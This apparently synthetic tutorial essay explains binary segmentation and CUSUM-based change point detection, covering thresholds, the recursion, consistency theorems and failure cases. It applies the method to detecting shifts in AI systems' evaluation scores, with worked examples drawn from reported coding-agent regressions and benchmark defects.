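# Binary segmentation as a rule for detecting shifts in an AI system's behaviour across evaluation batches

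## Evaluation batches as a sequence with change points

Change point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with whether, how often and when the process behind a sequence of measurements, such as daily readings, changed. Yu (2020), in *A review on minimax rates in change point detection and localisation*, dates the field to the Second World War, when demand from the navy and manufacturers drove its development, and lists current uses from finance to climatology. Binary segmentation is one of its simplest and most popular methods. It finds the split with the largest scaled difference between the means before and after, cuts the sequence there, and repeats the search on each part until no remaining split has a large enough difference to accept.

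Testing an AI system on a schedule produces a sequence of this kind. A developer, a customer or an outside auditor picks a set of test tasks, runs the system on them every day, and records one number each time, such as the share of tasks it passed, the share of requests it refused, or the share of cases in which it failed in a particular way. Each run is a batch, and the number is the batch's score. An analyst can get the same kind of series from a deployed system's log by dividing it into days or hours and treating each one as a batch. When the score drops, someone has to decide whether the system has changed or the drop is due to chance.

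### Signal and noise in a batch score

Fryzlewicz (2014), in *Wild Binary Segmentation for Multiple Change-Point Detection*, starts from what is arguably the simplest model with change points:

X_t = f_t + ε_t, for t = 1, …, T.

Here X_t is the score of batch t, and T is the number of batches. The signal f_t is the expected score, the average the team would get if it could rerun batch t endlessly under that day's conditions, and it can't be observed directly. The noise ε_t is the difference between the actual score and f_t, and it has mean zero. The model's one strong assumption is that f_t is piecewise constant, meaning it stays flat between jumps.

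A change point is a batch after which the expected score changes, and N is the number of change points. Three more symbols describe how hard the problem is. The smallest spacing between two neighbouring changes, or between a change and either end of the record, is δ. The smallest jump in the mean is κ, and the standard deviation of a single batch score is σ. For example, if a system's expected pass rate is 0.58 for the first 40 of 100 days, 0.50 for the next 30 and 0.55 for the last 30, then N = 2, δ = 30 and κ = 0.05.

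Real systems are messier than this model. Fryzlewicz defends it as a training ground, arguing that a method that fails on it should not be expected to do well in more complex settings. That is a fair reason to begin with it, but a method that succeeds here may still fail on real scores. The model is also useful in practice, because its last flat stretch estimates how the system behaves now, and an analyst can compare the dates of its jumps with a record of outside events.

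If each of the m tasks in a batch passes independently with probability p, the standard deviation of the batch's pass rate is σ = √(p(1 − p)/m). For a coding agent that usually passes 58% of its tasks, σ is about 0.07 with a daily batch of 50 tasks and about 0.026 with a weekly batch of 350.

With a standard deviation of seven percentage points in the daily score, an agent that has not changed will pass 25 or fewer of its 50 tasks, a score of 0.50 or worse, about one day in six. Suppose the true pass rate falls by five points. The difference between one day's score and the previous day's has a standard deviation of 0.07 × √2, or about 0.10, which is twice the size of the fall. If the team instead compares the mean of the 30 days before the fall with the mean of the 30 days after it, the standard deviation of the difference drops to about 0.018, and the fall is nearly three times as large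 as the noise. Because the noise in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of batches, a jump half as large needs four times as many batches on each side to be equally large relative to the noise. The CUSUM contrast, the quantity that binary segmentation maximises, is a scaled version of this before-and-after difference.

The figure of 0.07 can overstate day-to-day noise when the team reuses the same 50 tasks every day. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have been easier or harder, and the other comes from the model answering the same question differently on different attempts. The square-root formula covers both, but day-to-day variation on a fixed task list contains only the second. If the agent always passes the same 29 tasks and always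 fails the other 21, it scores 0.58 every day with no noise. The noise reaches the full 0.07 only if the agent has a 58% chance of passing each task.

Actual agents fall in between. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. One configuration averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about half of the 2.2 that the formula gives. Another averaged 22.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, close to the formula's 1.9. The second agent ran at temperature zero, which should in theory remove randomness from a model's output, but its ten scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The paper attributes the remaining variation to causes such as floating-point arithmetic and the way servers process requests in parallel.

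For a fixed list, 0.07 is an upper limit for σ if tasks pass or fail independently, which would not hold if, for example, a server fault made many tasks fail at once. A team can measure its own σ by rerunning an unchanged system, but Wang warns that the spread of a few whole-run averages can be quite inaccurate and that using results for individual questions improves the estimate. Reusing the same tasks works well for monitoring because the choice of tasks has the same effect every day and cancels out when days are compared. However, a fall on those 50 tasks may not extend to others.

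### What can move the score

If the expected score has changed, the obvious explanation is that the model itself has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a 2026 paper on detecting altered models from the outside, lists fine-tuning, quantisation (storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision), distillation into another model and further reinforcement learning among the modifications a deployed model can undergo. The suspected changes reported in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) suggest that customers are not always told about such modifications.

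Changes to the software around a model can also shift its behaviour. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the company's coding agent to three product changes that did not affect the underlying API. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, and it reversed this on April 7. On March 26 it shipped a caching change with a bug that made the agent discard its earlier reasoning on every turn, which it fixed on April 10. On April 16 it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, then withdrew it on April 20 after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

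In the notation above, a team tracking Claude Opus 4.6 at default settings could have faced six change points in under seven weeks, two of them three days apart, so δ = 3. The jumps were probably small as well. If we read the drop from the prompt as three percentage points, it is less than half of σ for a 50-task batch and about equal to σ for 350 tasks. It is not very surprising that Anthropic at first found the reports hard to tell from normal variation, or that its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems.

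Faults in serving hardware and low-level software can also shift scores. InfoQ (2025) summarised Anthropic's account of three overlapping infrastructure faults: a routing error, a misconfiguration of the company's TPU servers (Google's AI chips), and a compiler bug. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A fault that affects only part of the traffic has a smaller effect on the average score. If a similar fault had affected 16% of the tasks in the running example and halved their pass rate, the expected score would have fallen by 0.16 × 0.29, a little under five percentage points.

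The grader can also cause a shift, even when the system under test has not changed. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents, and found defects in 28 of them. Twelve of these arose after release, when outside software that the tasks depend on changed. After the team repaired the benchmark, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, while their ranking stayed almost the same. That is a larger jump than the one from the prompt change above, and it came entirely from the benchmark. Replacing one kind of grader with another can change scores even more. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared a coding benchmark's automated grader with the decisions of software maintainers. The benchmark's own reference solutions score 100% with the automated grader, but the maintainers would have merged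 only 68% of them.

User inputs are the remaining source. They can easily change a score computed from a deployment log, though they cannot change one computed on a fixed task list. A model might refuse 60% of requests on a sensitive subject and 2% of all others. If that subject grows from 5% to 10% of the traffic, the overall refusal rate rises from 4.9% to 7.8%, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

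A change point is therefore evidence that the score moved, but it doesn't show why. To find the cause, a team needs other material, such as a dated record of releases, an old version it can rerun, and stored outputs it can pass through both the old and new graders. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered benchmark releases with a public record of what changed, which would at least let a team check whether a jump in the scores coincides with a new release of the benchmark.

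It is also a mistake to assume that a system has not changed because its score is flat. Song (2026) proves in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* that, for independent observations, no test that uses only the chosen score can detect a change more often than it raises false alarms if the change leaves the score's distribution the same. Anthropic's caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A team whose test tasks run without idling that long would have seen no trace of the bug in its scores, however many batches it collected and whatever method it used.

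### Whether, when and how soon

Someone who asks if a system has changed may want to know whether anything changed at all, when it changed, or how soon after a change they could detect it. Statisticians treat these questions separately because they differ in difficulty and need different guarantees.

Deciding whether anything changed is a testing problem. It is fairly easy when the team chooses a date beforehand, such as a known release, and compares the batches on either side. It is harder when the team tries all 99 possible splits of 100 batches and keeps the one with the largest difference, because the largest of 99 differences will look impressive even when nothing has changed. Song makes the general point that a threshold suited to one prespecified date may no longer control the error rate when the analyst has searched for the date.

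Localisation means estimating when a change happened. The localisation error is the distance, in batches, between the estimated change point and the true one. Yu notes that testing whether a change happened is generally easier than localising it, and a team may well be sure that its agent got worse in March without being able to say in which week.

Both questions belong to offline analysis, in which the analyst examines a finished record once. The usual standard for an offline method is consistency. Yu calls a method consistent if, with probability tending to one as T grows, it finds exactly the right number of changes and places each with an error that becomes negligible relative to δ. The definition measures error against the spacing between changes because an error of two batches matters little when changes are 50 batches apart but is serious when they are three apart. Consistency describes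 what happens as records grow without limit, so it does not by itself give the chance of a correct answer on a record of 100 batches.

No method is consistent under all conditions. If the jumps are small and close together relative to the noise, the data do not contain enough information to locate them. The detection boundary is the signal strength below which no method, however much computation it uses, can reliably find the changes. It is a benchmark for any procedure, since one that needs much stronger signals is failing to use information in the data.

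In online monitoring, scores arrive one at a time and the team decides after each batch whether to raise an alarm. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as declaring a change as soon as possible while controlling false alarms. The detection delay is the number of batches between a change and the alarm it causes. One common measure of false alarms is the average run length, the expected number of batches before an alarm when nothing has changed.

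Making false alarms rarer also makes detection slower, as a crude rule for the 50-task example shows. Suppose the team raises an alarm whenever a day's score is 0.50 or lower. If the true pass rate falls from 0.58 to 0.50, the alarm comes after about two days on average, but if the rate stays at 0.58, a false alarm comes roughly every six days. Lowering the limit to 0.40 increases the average run length to about four months and the average delay to about ten days.

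Running an offline method every morning does not make it an online method, since each run adds another chance of a false alarm. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) also points out that offline procedures assume a number of observations fixed in advance, whereas that number depends on the data when a team stops at an alarm.

### Xie's case for monitoring as change-point detection

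In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, an invited discussion for *The American Statistician*, Yao Xie (2026) argues that the online version of the problem is the right way to think about deployed language models, because people do not use them one isolated question at a time. Prompts depend on earlier answers, tools feed results back in, and users adapt. Xie records each completed interaction as a prompt with its context, a response, and any feedback that followed. From each record and the history before it, the analyst computes a score for a property of interest, such as reliability or safety. An alarm goes off the first time a statistic built from the scores so far exceeds a limit, which the analyst sets to control false alarms under a reference period of normal behaviour.

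On this view, the question after deployment becomes "Has the system's behavior changed?" rather than whether a given answer is good. Xie's reason is that good results before release may not last, because user populations shift, the documents a system retrieves from change, model updates alter behaviour, and hostile users turn up. The monitored score could be the rate of human corrections or the error rate for one subgroup of users, and an alarm might lead developers to recalibrate the system, have people review it or suspend a feature.

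The argument describes the task persuasively, but it comes from a position paper with no experiments, and it leaves open which score to monitor and how long a real change would take to show. Xie also says that the simplest model, with one distribution before the change and another after it, is probably not the most relevant one for language models, because each interaction depends on those before it. Averaging many interactions into a batch score loses some of that detail and slows detection, since the team has to wait for the batch to finish. However, it produces a short series of numbers to which the signal-plus-noise model might plausibly apply.

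## How binary segmentation works

Binary segmentation searches for an unknown number of changes one at a time, each time looking for the split with the largest CUSUM contrast.

### The CUSUM contrast

Suppose a record has T batches and a candidate split leaves k of them after it. The contrast at that split is

C = √(k(T − k)/T) × |mean of the first T − k scores − mean of the last k scores|.

The same formula applies to a shorter stretch of the record, with T replaced by the number of batches in that stretch. CUSUM is short for "cumulative sums", and *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection* (Wang, Yu and Rinaldo, 2018) traces it to a 1954 paper by Page on online detection. Page's own CUSUM rule is a different procedure that accumulates evidence batch by batch.

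The square root in front makes the differences comparable across splits. A difference between two means is noisier when one of them averages only a few batches. If the noise is independent from batch to batch, the difference has standard deviation σ√(T/(k(T − k))), and multiplying by the square root reduces this to σ for every split. Without it, the largest difference would usually appear near one end of the record, where a single unusually high or low batch can determine one of the means.

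If the expected score jumps by κ at the split and nowhere else, the jump contributes κ√(k(T − k)/T) to the contrast. The coding agent has 100 daily batches of 50 tasks, so σ is seven percentage points. If its pass rate falls by five points halfway through the record, the fall contributes 25 points (3.6σ). The same fall contributes 15 points (2.1σ) if it happens ten days before the end, and 8.5 points (1.2σ) if it happens three days before the end. A longer history before the change does not help much, because the factor multiplying κ can never exceed the square root of the number of batches after the change.

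Least squares and the likelihood-ratio test also lead to the same split. When a flat line and a line with one step at the candidate split are each fitted to the scores by least squares, the step lowers the sum of squared residuals by exactly C². The split with the largest contrast is therefore also the best-fitting single step, as Fryzlewicz points out. This follows from algebra and holds for any list of numbers. The likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the data are with and without a change at the split. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) shows that for independent Gaussian noise with known σ, the test statistic is C²/σ².

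The difference between the two means at the winning split estimates the size of the jump, but it tends to be too large because the analyst picks the split partly for its large difference and reports a change only if it passes a threshold. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated records of 100 observations with a jump of half a standard deviation in the middle. The test had about a 50% chance of detecting the change, and the estimated jump was 62% too large on average. With 400 observations, it was 7.4% too large. A team that only just detects a fall in its agent's pass rate should therefore expect the true fall to be smaller than the one it measured.

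### The recursion

The whole method fits in a few lines, where ζ is the threshold and C(b) is the contrast for a split after batch b, computed only on batches s to e.

```
segment(s, e):
    if s = e, stop
    compute C(b) for every b from s to e − 1
    let b* be the split with the largest C(b)
    if C(b*) > ζ:
        record a change after batch b*
        segment(s, b*)
        segment(b* + 1, e)
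    otherwise, stop
```

The analyst starts the procedure by calling segment(1, T). The method is greedy because it makes the best single cut at each stage and never moves an earlier one.

In an invented example, a team runs a batch of 350 tasks every week for twelve weeks, so σ is about 2.6 percentage points. The expected pass rate is 58% for the first five weeks, 48% for the next four and 56% for the last three. The scores are 59, 56, 60, 57, 58, then 49, 46, 50, 47, then 56, 54, 58. The team sets the threshold at σ√(2 log T), using the natural logarithm, which comes to 5.8 points.

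| Split after week | First scan, weeks 1–12 | Same scan without noise | Second scan, weeks 6–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.9 | |
| 3 | 8.3 | 7.7 | |
| 4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | |
| 5 | **11.2** | **11.2** | |
| 6 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 3.7 | **10.5** |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 11 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

In the first scan, the highest-scoring split is after week 5. The mean is 58 before it and 51.4 after it, a difference of 6.57. Multiplying by √(5 × 7/12), or 1.71, gives 11.2. This is above the threshold of 5.8, so the team records a change and splits the data there.

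The second change, after week 9, has a contrast of only 3.7 in this scan because the nine weeks before it include both good and bad scores. They average 53.6, close to the 56 that follows. Once the cut has removed the first five weeks, the second scan compares 48 with 56, and the contrast rises to 10.5. Several other splits in the second scan also exceed the threshold, but the rule accepts only the one with the largest contrast and then searches again on either side.

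The largest contrast in each of the three remaining stretches is below the threshold (1.1 in weeks 1–5, 1.2 in weeks 6–9 and 2.4 in weeks 10–12), so the recursion stops. It has correctly found two changes, after weeks 5 and 9. However, the jumps in this example are three to four times σ, which makes them easier to find than most real changes would be.

### When to stop

The usual argument for the limit σ√(2 log T) assumes a flat record. At any one split, C/σ is then the absolute value of a standard normal variable. A record has T − 1 splits, so the chance that C exceeds a limit at one or more of them is at most T − 1 times the chance at a single split. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that this bound tends to zero as T grows if the limit on C is σ√(2 log T).

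For 100 daily batches, the threshold is about 3.03σ, or 21 points. The five-point fall described earlier would need at least 24 days on each side to reach that threshold by its own contribution alone. The bound on the chance of a false split is about 0.24 at this length, which is not very reassuring. The true chance is lower, because the bound doesn't account for the strong correlation between contrasts at neighbouring splits.

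Simulation gives a more accurate threshold. The analyst generates many flat records of the same length, notes the largest contrast in each, and sets ζ so that only, say, 1% of these contrasts exceed it. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz also found that false splits cluster near the two ends of the record. An analyst who requires a minimum number of batches on each side of a split can therefore use a lower threshold, but will miss very recent changes.

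All this covers a single scan, but the recursion makes several, on stretches whose ends depend on the data. To bound the noise on every possible stretch at once, Fryzlewicz uses σ√(8 log T) in the proof, which is twice σ√(2 log T). The smaller value became a default through simulations of wild binary segmentation, a variant that also searches many shorter stretches. Fryzlewicz tried different multiples of σ√(2 log T) and found that a multiple of about 1 came closest to the right number of changes. For plain binary segmentation, the consistency theorem generally requires a higher threshold, so σ√(2 log T) is a sensible starting value but has no guarantee.

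The threshold also requires a value for σ. Fryzlewicz suggests estimating it with the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect.

The strengthened Schwarz criterion avoids both choices. The analyst sets ζ to zero, lets the recursion cut until only single batches remain, and ranks all the candidate changes by their contrasts. Let RSS_j be the sum of squared residuals after fitting the first j candidates. The analyst then picks the j that minimises

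(T/2) log(RSS_j/T) + j(log T)^α.

The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second adds a fixed penalty for each change. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary Schwarz criterion. Fryzlewicz, who proposed the strengthened form for wild binary segmentation, uses α = 1.01. The analyst doesn't need to know σ, because rescaling the noise adds the same constant to the criterion for every j.

In the twelve-week example, the criterion equals 18.5 with no change, 17.1 with one, 10.1 with two and 11.2 with three, so minimising it also gives two changes. The analyst must set a maximum number of changes in advance, because with eleven changes in twelve weeks every batch has its own mean, the residuals are zero and the logarithm goes to minus infinity.

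The two stopping rules are closely related. When σ is known, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024), in *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem*, write the ordinary criterion as RSS_j/σ² + 2j log T. One more split lowers the first term by C²/σ² and raises the second by 2 log T, so it lowers the criterion exactly when C exceeds σ√(2 log T).

But they can disagree, because the threshold rule stops as soon as one scan finds no contrast above the threshold. Suppose the expected weekly score is 58 for four weeks, 51 for the next four and 58 again for the last four. Ignoring noise, the largest contrast in the first scan is 5.7, just under the threshold of 5.8, so the recursion stops without detecting either change. If it had split the series after week 4, the largest contrast in the remaining eight weeks would have been 9.9. The known-σ criterion is calculated over the whole ranking. It is 19.3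 with no change, 19.5 with one and 9.9 with two, so it selects both changes. This matters for AI systems because a product change that a company ships and later withdraws, like the prompt instruction in Anthropic's coding agent, produces this kind of dip and recovery.

### The cost of the search

If the analyst first stores the running totals of the scores, each contrast takes a fixed number of operations, so scanning T batches takes a number of operations proportional to T. When the cuts fall near the middle of their stretches, the stretches roughly halve in length each round and about log T rounds are enough, so the total is typically proportional to T log T. In the worst case, each cut removes a single batch from one end, and the total grows in proportion to T².

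Binary segmentation finds one cut at a time and takes on the order of T log T operations for T batches, while methods that find the best-fitting set of changes overall often take on the order of T². For a few hundred evaluation batches, the difference doesn't matter in practice, so speed is a poor reason to prefer binary segmentation. The difference does matter for deployment logs, which can be much longer. A month of traffic cut into one-second slots has 2.6 million batches, for which T log T is about 55 million (using base 2) and T² is nearly seven trillion.

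### Why a search for one change works when there are several

Fitting a single step to a signal with two or more changes means fitting the wrong model. For shifts in the mean, the best-fitting step still falls at a real change when there is no noise, rather than somewhere between changes. Venkatraman proved this in 1992 by showing that the noiseless CUSUM contrast on any stretch containing changes reaches its maximum at one of them.

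The reason is geometric. Take the noiseless scores on a stretch and subtract their mean, which leaves the contrast unchanged. Let x be the fraction of the stretch that lies before the split, and let A(x) be the running total of the scores up to the split, divided by the number of batches in the stretch. The contrast is then proportional to

|A(x)| / √(x(1 − x)).

Between two neighbouring change points the signal is constant, so A(x) is a straight line, αx + β. Differentiating A(x)/√(x(1 − x)) shows that its slope has the same sign as (α + 2β)x − β, which is also linear in x and equals −β at x = 0 and α + β at x = 1.

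Suppose the contrast had a peak strictly between the two change points, at a point where A(x) is positive. The slope would have to change from positive to negative there, which requires both β and α + β to be negative. These are the values of the line αx + β at x = 0 and x = 1, so the line would be negative everywhere in between, and A(x) couldn't be positive. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative A(x).

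The contrast therefore can't rise and then fall within a flat section, so its highest value there is at one of the section's ends. Since the contrast shrinks to zero towards the two ends of the whole stretch, the overall maximum has to be at a change point. In the noiseless column of the table, for example, the contrast climbs to 11.2 at the first change, drops almost to zero, climbs to 3.7 at the second change and then declines.

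After a cut at a true change, each part still consists of flat sections but contains fewer changes, so the same reasoning applies to the next scan. When no changes are left, the noiseless contrast is zero everywhere. Rice and Zhang (2020), in *Consistency of binary segmentation for multiple change point estimation with functional data*, prove the peak property for scores that are vectors or whole curves, using the length of the difference instead of its absolute value. A team could therefore scan several evaluation scores together.

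The result holds only if the expected score is constant between jumps and the contrast is the CUSUM contrast or another with the same property. Other contrasts are easy to swap in, and *Seeded Binary Segmentation* (2020) recommends doing so when the data are not of the simple Gaussian kind. However, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz warn that binary segmentation is suitable only if the new contrast would also pick out a true change in noiseless data with several changes. The natural contrast for changes of slope fails this test. In *LABS*, Fryzlewicz (2026) gives an example of a signal for which this contrast peaks midway between two real changes.

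Even for shifts in the mean, noise can move the largest contrast away from the real changes. The proof establishes where the peak lies without noise, but not that it is high or sharp enough to stay there when noise is added. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz give an example with 200 observations and no dominant change, in which the largest contrast falls around observation 30, far from every real change. The method works best when one change stands out on each stretch, but they add that it may be difficult to know beforehand whether a given record meets this condition. Consistency theorems therefore assume that the changes are large enough and far enough apart.

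### Origins

Wang and colleagues cite Scott and Knott (1974) and Vostrikova (1981) as early sources for binary segmentation, and Rice and Zhang note that Vostrikova is usually credited with it. The idea of repeatedly cutting data in two is older, and Fryzlewicz finds the same logic in a 1963 method by Morgan and Sonquist for choosing which variables to split data on. He also finds it in the classification and regression trees that Breiman and colleagues introduced in 1984.

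Vostrikova proved that binary segmentation is consistent for a fixed number of changes. According to Fryzlewicz, the stopping rule in that work was hard to compute because it had to account for randomness in the change points already found. Venkatraman's 1992 work, which contains the peak property, extended the consistency result to records in which the number of changes grows with T, but its bounds on the localisation error were not the best possible. In 1997, Bai studied the method for a fixed number of changes and noise that may be correlated over time, without referring to the earlier papers.

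## What its consistency theorem guarantees

Fryzlewicz's 2014 paper introducing wild binary segmentation also contains a new consistency theorem for the plain method, Theorem 3.1. It allows the jumps to shrink as the record grows and bounds the localisation error more tightly than earlier work did. For jumps of fixed size, the theorem requires changes to be further apart than the order of T^(3/4) batches. That exponent is probably too low, for reasons given at the end of this section, but the argument behind it still shows why binary segmentation has trouble with changes that lie close together.

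### The conditions and the guarantee

The theorem assumes that the noise is Gaussian, is independent from batch to batch, and has a known variance. Fryzlewicz sets this variance to 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ instead, κ and ζ become κ/σ and ζ/σ. The expected score must also stay within fixed bounds, which a pass rate always does.

The conditions on the changes are rates, meaning that they describe how spacing and jump size may behave as T grows. The spacing δ must be at least of order T^Θ, where Θ is at most 1, and the smallest jump κ must be at least of order T^(−ϖ), where ϖ is zero or more. If ϖ = 0, the jumps do not shrink. If Θ = 1, even the shortest stretch between changes is a fixed share of the record. The two exponents must satisfy

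Θ − ϖ/2 > 3/4.

The number of changes N has no separate limit and can grow with T as far as the spacing allows.

The permitted thresholds ζ depend on Θ. When Θ is below 1, the analyst sets ζ = c·T^θ, where c is any positive constant and θ lies strictly between 1 − Θ and Θ − 1/2 − ϖ. When Θ = 1, the range is much wider, from a multiple of (log T)^p for some p above 1/2 up to a multiple of T^θ for some θ below 1/2 − ϖ.

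Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − C₁/T, binary segmentation finds exactly N changes and places every one of them within

C · T² δ⁻² κ⁻² log T

batches of the truth, where C and C₁ are constants that do not depend on T. For example, if the jumps have a fixed size and δ grows like T^0.9, the threshold exponent can be anything between 0.1 and 0.4, and the error is at most of order T^0.2 log T. If δ is a fixed share of T, the error is at most of order log T.

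The probability 1 − C₁/T applies to a single analysis of a finished record, not to repeated analyses as batches arrive. It is a lower bound on the chance that the √(8 log T) noise bound mentioned earlier and a similar bound for scaled sums of the noise hold simultaneously. The rest of the proof is deterministic, because if both bounds hold and T is large enough, the algorithm always finds each change and then stops.

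The theorem gives no numerical guarantee for a record of 100 batches, because its constants are unknown. Lu, Banerjee and Michailidis (2017), in *Intelligent Sampling and Inference for Multiple Change Points*, needed a value for one of them, C, to build confidence intervals and found none in the literature on binary segmentation. The exponent 3/4 only describes scaling, so a record 100 times longer requires spacing about 32 times larger. Although 100^(3/4) is about 32, this doesn't show that changes 32 batches apart are safe in a record of 100 batches.

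To get intervals anyway, Lu and colleagues suggest splitting the data. The analyst runs binary segmentation on the odd-numbered observations, then uses the even-numbered ones to refit a single step around each estimated change. The refitted position has a known approximate distribution, which depends only on the size of the jump relative to the noise. A team could do this with evaluation batches, but each stage would use only half the data, and the intervals are valid only if the first stage found the right changes.

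### Where the three-quarters comes from

The exponent comes from two requirements. The threshold must be low enough to accept a split while real changes remain undetected, and high enough to reject what remains of a change after an earlier split was placed slightly away from its true location.

The upper limit depends on how small the noiseless contrast can get on a stretch that still contains a change. Number the batches of the stretch from 1 to n, and let D(b) be the running total, up to batch b, of each noiseless score minus the stretch's mean. The contrast after batch b is then

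|D(b)| × √(n/(b(n − b))),

and the square root is never smaller than 2/√n. Suppose there is a jump of size κ after batch η, with δ flat batches on each side. The slope of D changes by κ at that point, so

|D(η − δ) − 2D(η) + D(η + δ)| = κδ.

For this to hold, |D| must be at least κδ/4 at one of the three positions. The largest contrast on the stretch is therefore at least κδ/(2√n), and so at least κδ/(2√T).

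The contrast can be this small, to within a factor of two. If the score jumps by κ halfway through the record and returns to normal δ batches later, the largest noiseless contrast is κδ/√T. The analyst can be sure of accepting the first split only if ζ is below roughly that value.

The lower limit depends on how badly noise can misplace a split. As the candidate split moves d batches away from a true change, the noiseless contrast falls. According to Fryzlewicz's proof, its square falls by at least a constant times dδκ²/T. The noise in those d batches can make up for a loss of about σκ√(d log T). The loss outgrows this once d exceeds the order of

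σ²T² log T/(δ²κ²),

which is the localisation error in the theorem.

If a split is d batches off, one of the two new stretches has d batches at its end that belong on the other side of the change. On a long stretch, these misplaced batches produce a contrast of about κ√d at the true position. For the largest permitted d, this leftover contrast is of order σ(T/δ)√log T. The jump size cancels because a larger jump increases the contrast for a given d but reduces the largest permitted d. If ζ is below the leftover contrast, the algorithm can record the same change twice.

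Leaving out constants, the threshold must therefore satisfy

σ(T/δ)√log T < ζ < κδ/√T.

Such a threshold exists only if δ² is larger than (σ/κ) T^(3/2) √log T. This means δ must exceed √(σ/κ) T^(3/4) (log T)^(1/4), where the log factor grows slowly.

The published proof has the same structure. One lemma shows that the contrast stays above the order of T^(Θ − 1/2 − ϖ) while undetected changes remain, and another shows that it drops below roughly T^(1 − Θ) once all of them are found. The first exponent exceeds the second exactly when Θ − ϖ/2 > 3/4, so the theorem's condition holds exactly when a suitable threshold exists. When Θ − ϖ/2 is close to 3/4, the only power of T that still works as a threshold is T^(1/4 − ϖ/2).

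The common default threshold, σ√(2 log T), grows more slowly than T^(1/4). Between 100 and 10,000 batches it increases by a factor of 1.4, while T^(1/4) more than triples. A team that uses the default on a long record therefore has reason to suspect that two estimated changes close together may well describe a single change. With κ = σ, a split that is ten batches off can leave a remnant of about 3.2σ, which exceeds the default threshold of 3.03σ for 100 batches.

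Fryzlewicz also gives a simple way to improve the estimated positions afterwards. For each estimated change, the analyst recomputes the contrast using only the data between the midpoints of the segments on either side, then moves the estimate to the new maximum. This can reduce the localisation error when δ is small relative to T, but it doesn't relax the theorem's conditions, because it cannot restore a change that the recursion missed.

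### Changes that cancel

The factor of √T in the upper limit reflects a real weakness. Fryzlewicz illustrates it with 300 observations and changes at 130, 150 and 170, where the jump at 150 goes in the opposite direction to the other two. In the simulated data, the first scan's largest contrast falls around observation 100, so the first split misses all three changes.

The levels 0, κ, −κ and 0 fit this description. The deviations add up to 20κ by observation 150 and cancel out by observation 170. On the whole record, the noiseless contrast at 150 is only 2.3κ, even though the jump there is 2κ. It is still the highest point of the noiseless curve, as Venkatraman's result requires, but it is so low that noise can easily produce a higher point elsewhere.

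On observations 101 to 200, the contrast at 150 rises to 4κ, and the same simulated data reveal the middle change. The contrast is largest, at 6.3κ, on the interval from 131 to 170, which contains only the two middle levels, with 20 observations at each. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz attribute the failure to using the whole sample at once, which "averages away" the interesting features.

How much the jumps cancel depends on their direction as well as their spacing. If the score had instead fallen by κ at each of the same three dates, the contrast at 150 would have been 23.7κ, about ten times as large. Binary segmentation is therefore much better at detecting regressions that accumulate than at detecting a release that raises an agent's score, followed by one that lowers it too far and then a rollback.

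A bad first split is permanent if it passes the threshold. In this example, a cut at 100 happens to help the next scan, because the contrast at 150 is 3.3κ on observations 101 to 300. The algorithm may then find all three real changes, but it never removes the false one at 100. For the same reason, as Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz note, the first few changes that binary segmentation finds need not be the best-fitting set of that size.

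### Short shifts in long records

A single temporary shift can also go undetected, as in the earlier example of a four-week dip. Suppose the expected score moves by κ halfway through a record of T batches and returns to its old level L batches later. At the start of the shift, the mean before the split is normal, while the mean after it differs by only 2κL/T, because the L shifted batches are averaged with many normal ones. Multiplying by √T/2, the CUSUM factor for a split in the middle, gives a contrast of

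κL/√T.

If the analyst instead looks only at the last L batches before the shift and the L batches during it, the difference between the means is the full κ, and the contrast is

κ√(L/2).

The shorter interval gives a contrast √(T/(2L)) times as large. Adding more normal batches before the shift would raise the contrast further, towards κ√L, whereas normal batches after the shift dilute the signal.

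Suppose the coding agent now runs 350 tasks a day, so σ is about 2.6 percentage points, and its pass rate drops by ten points for ten days. In the middle of a 100-day record, the drop contributes 10 points to the contrast, or 3.8σ, which is above the default threshold of 3.0σ. In the middle of a 400-day record, it contributes only 5 points, or 1.9σ, which is below the threshold of 3.5σ for a record of that length. On the 20-day interval that isolates the start of the drop, the contrast is 22 points, or 8.5σ, however long the full record is.

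The extra 300 days have hidden an incident that was visible before. Extra days would instead make a lasting change halfway through the record easier to detect. The middle is close to the worst position for detecting a temporary shift. If the same ten-day drop began on day 81 of 100, it would contribute 20 points instead of 10, because fewer normal days would follow it.

Some shifts are too small and too short to detect, even on the best interval. With 350 tasks a day, the four-day, three-point drop from the prompt instruction in Anthropic's coding agent would contribute 1.2 points to the contrast in the middle of a 100-day record and 4.2 points on an interval that isolates one edge of the drop. Both are well below the threshold of about 8 points.

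Dilution also matters when a record grows. The theorem assumes that changes lie further apart in longer records. When a team keeps adding days to one record, T increases but the distance between two past changes stays the same. Eventually, those changes will be closer together than any rate such as T^(3/4) allows.

### Why the exponent is probably higher

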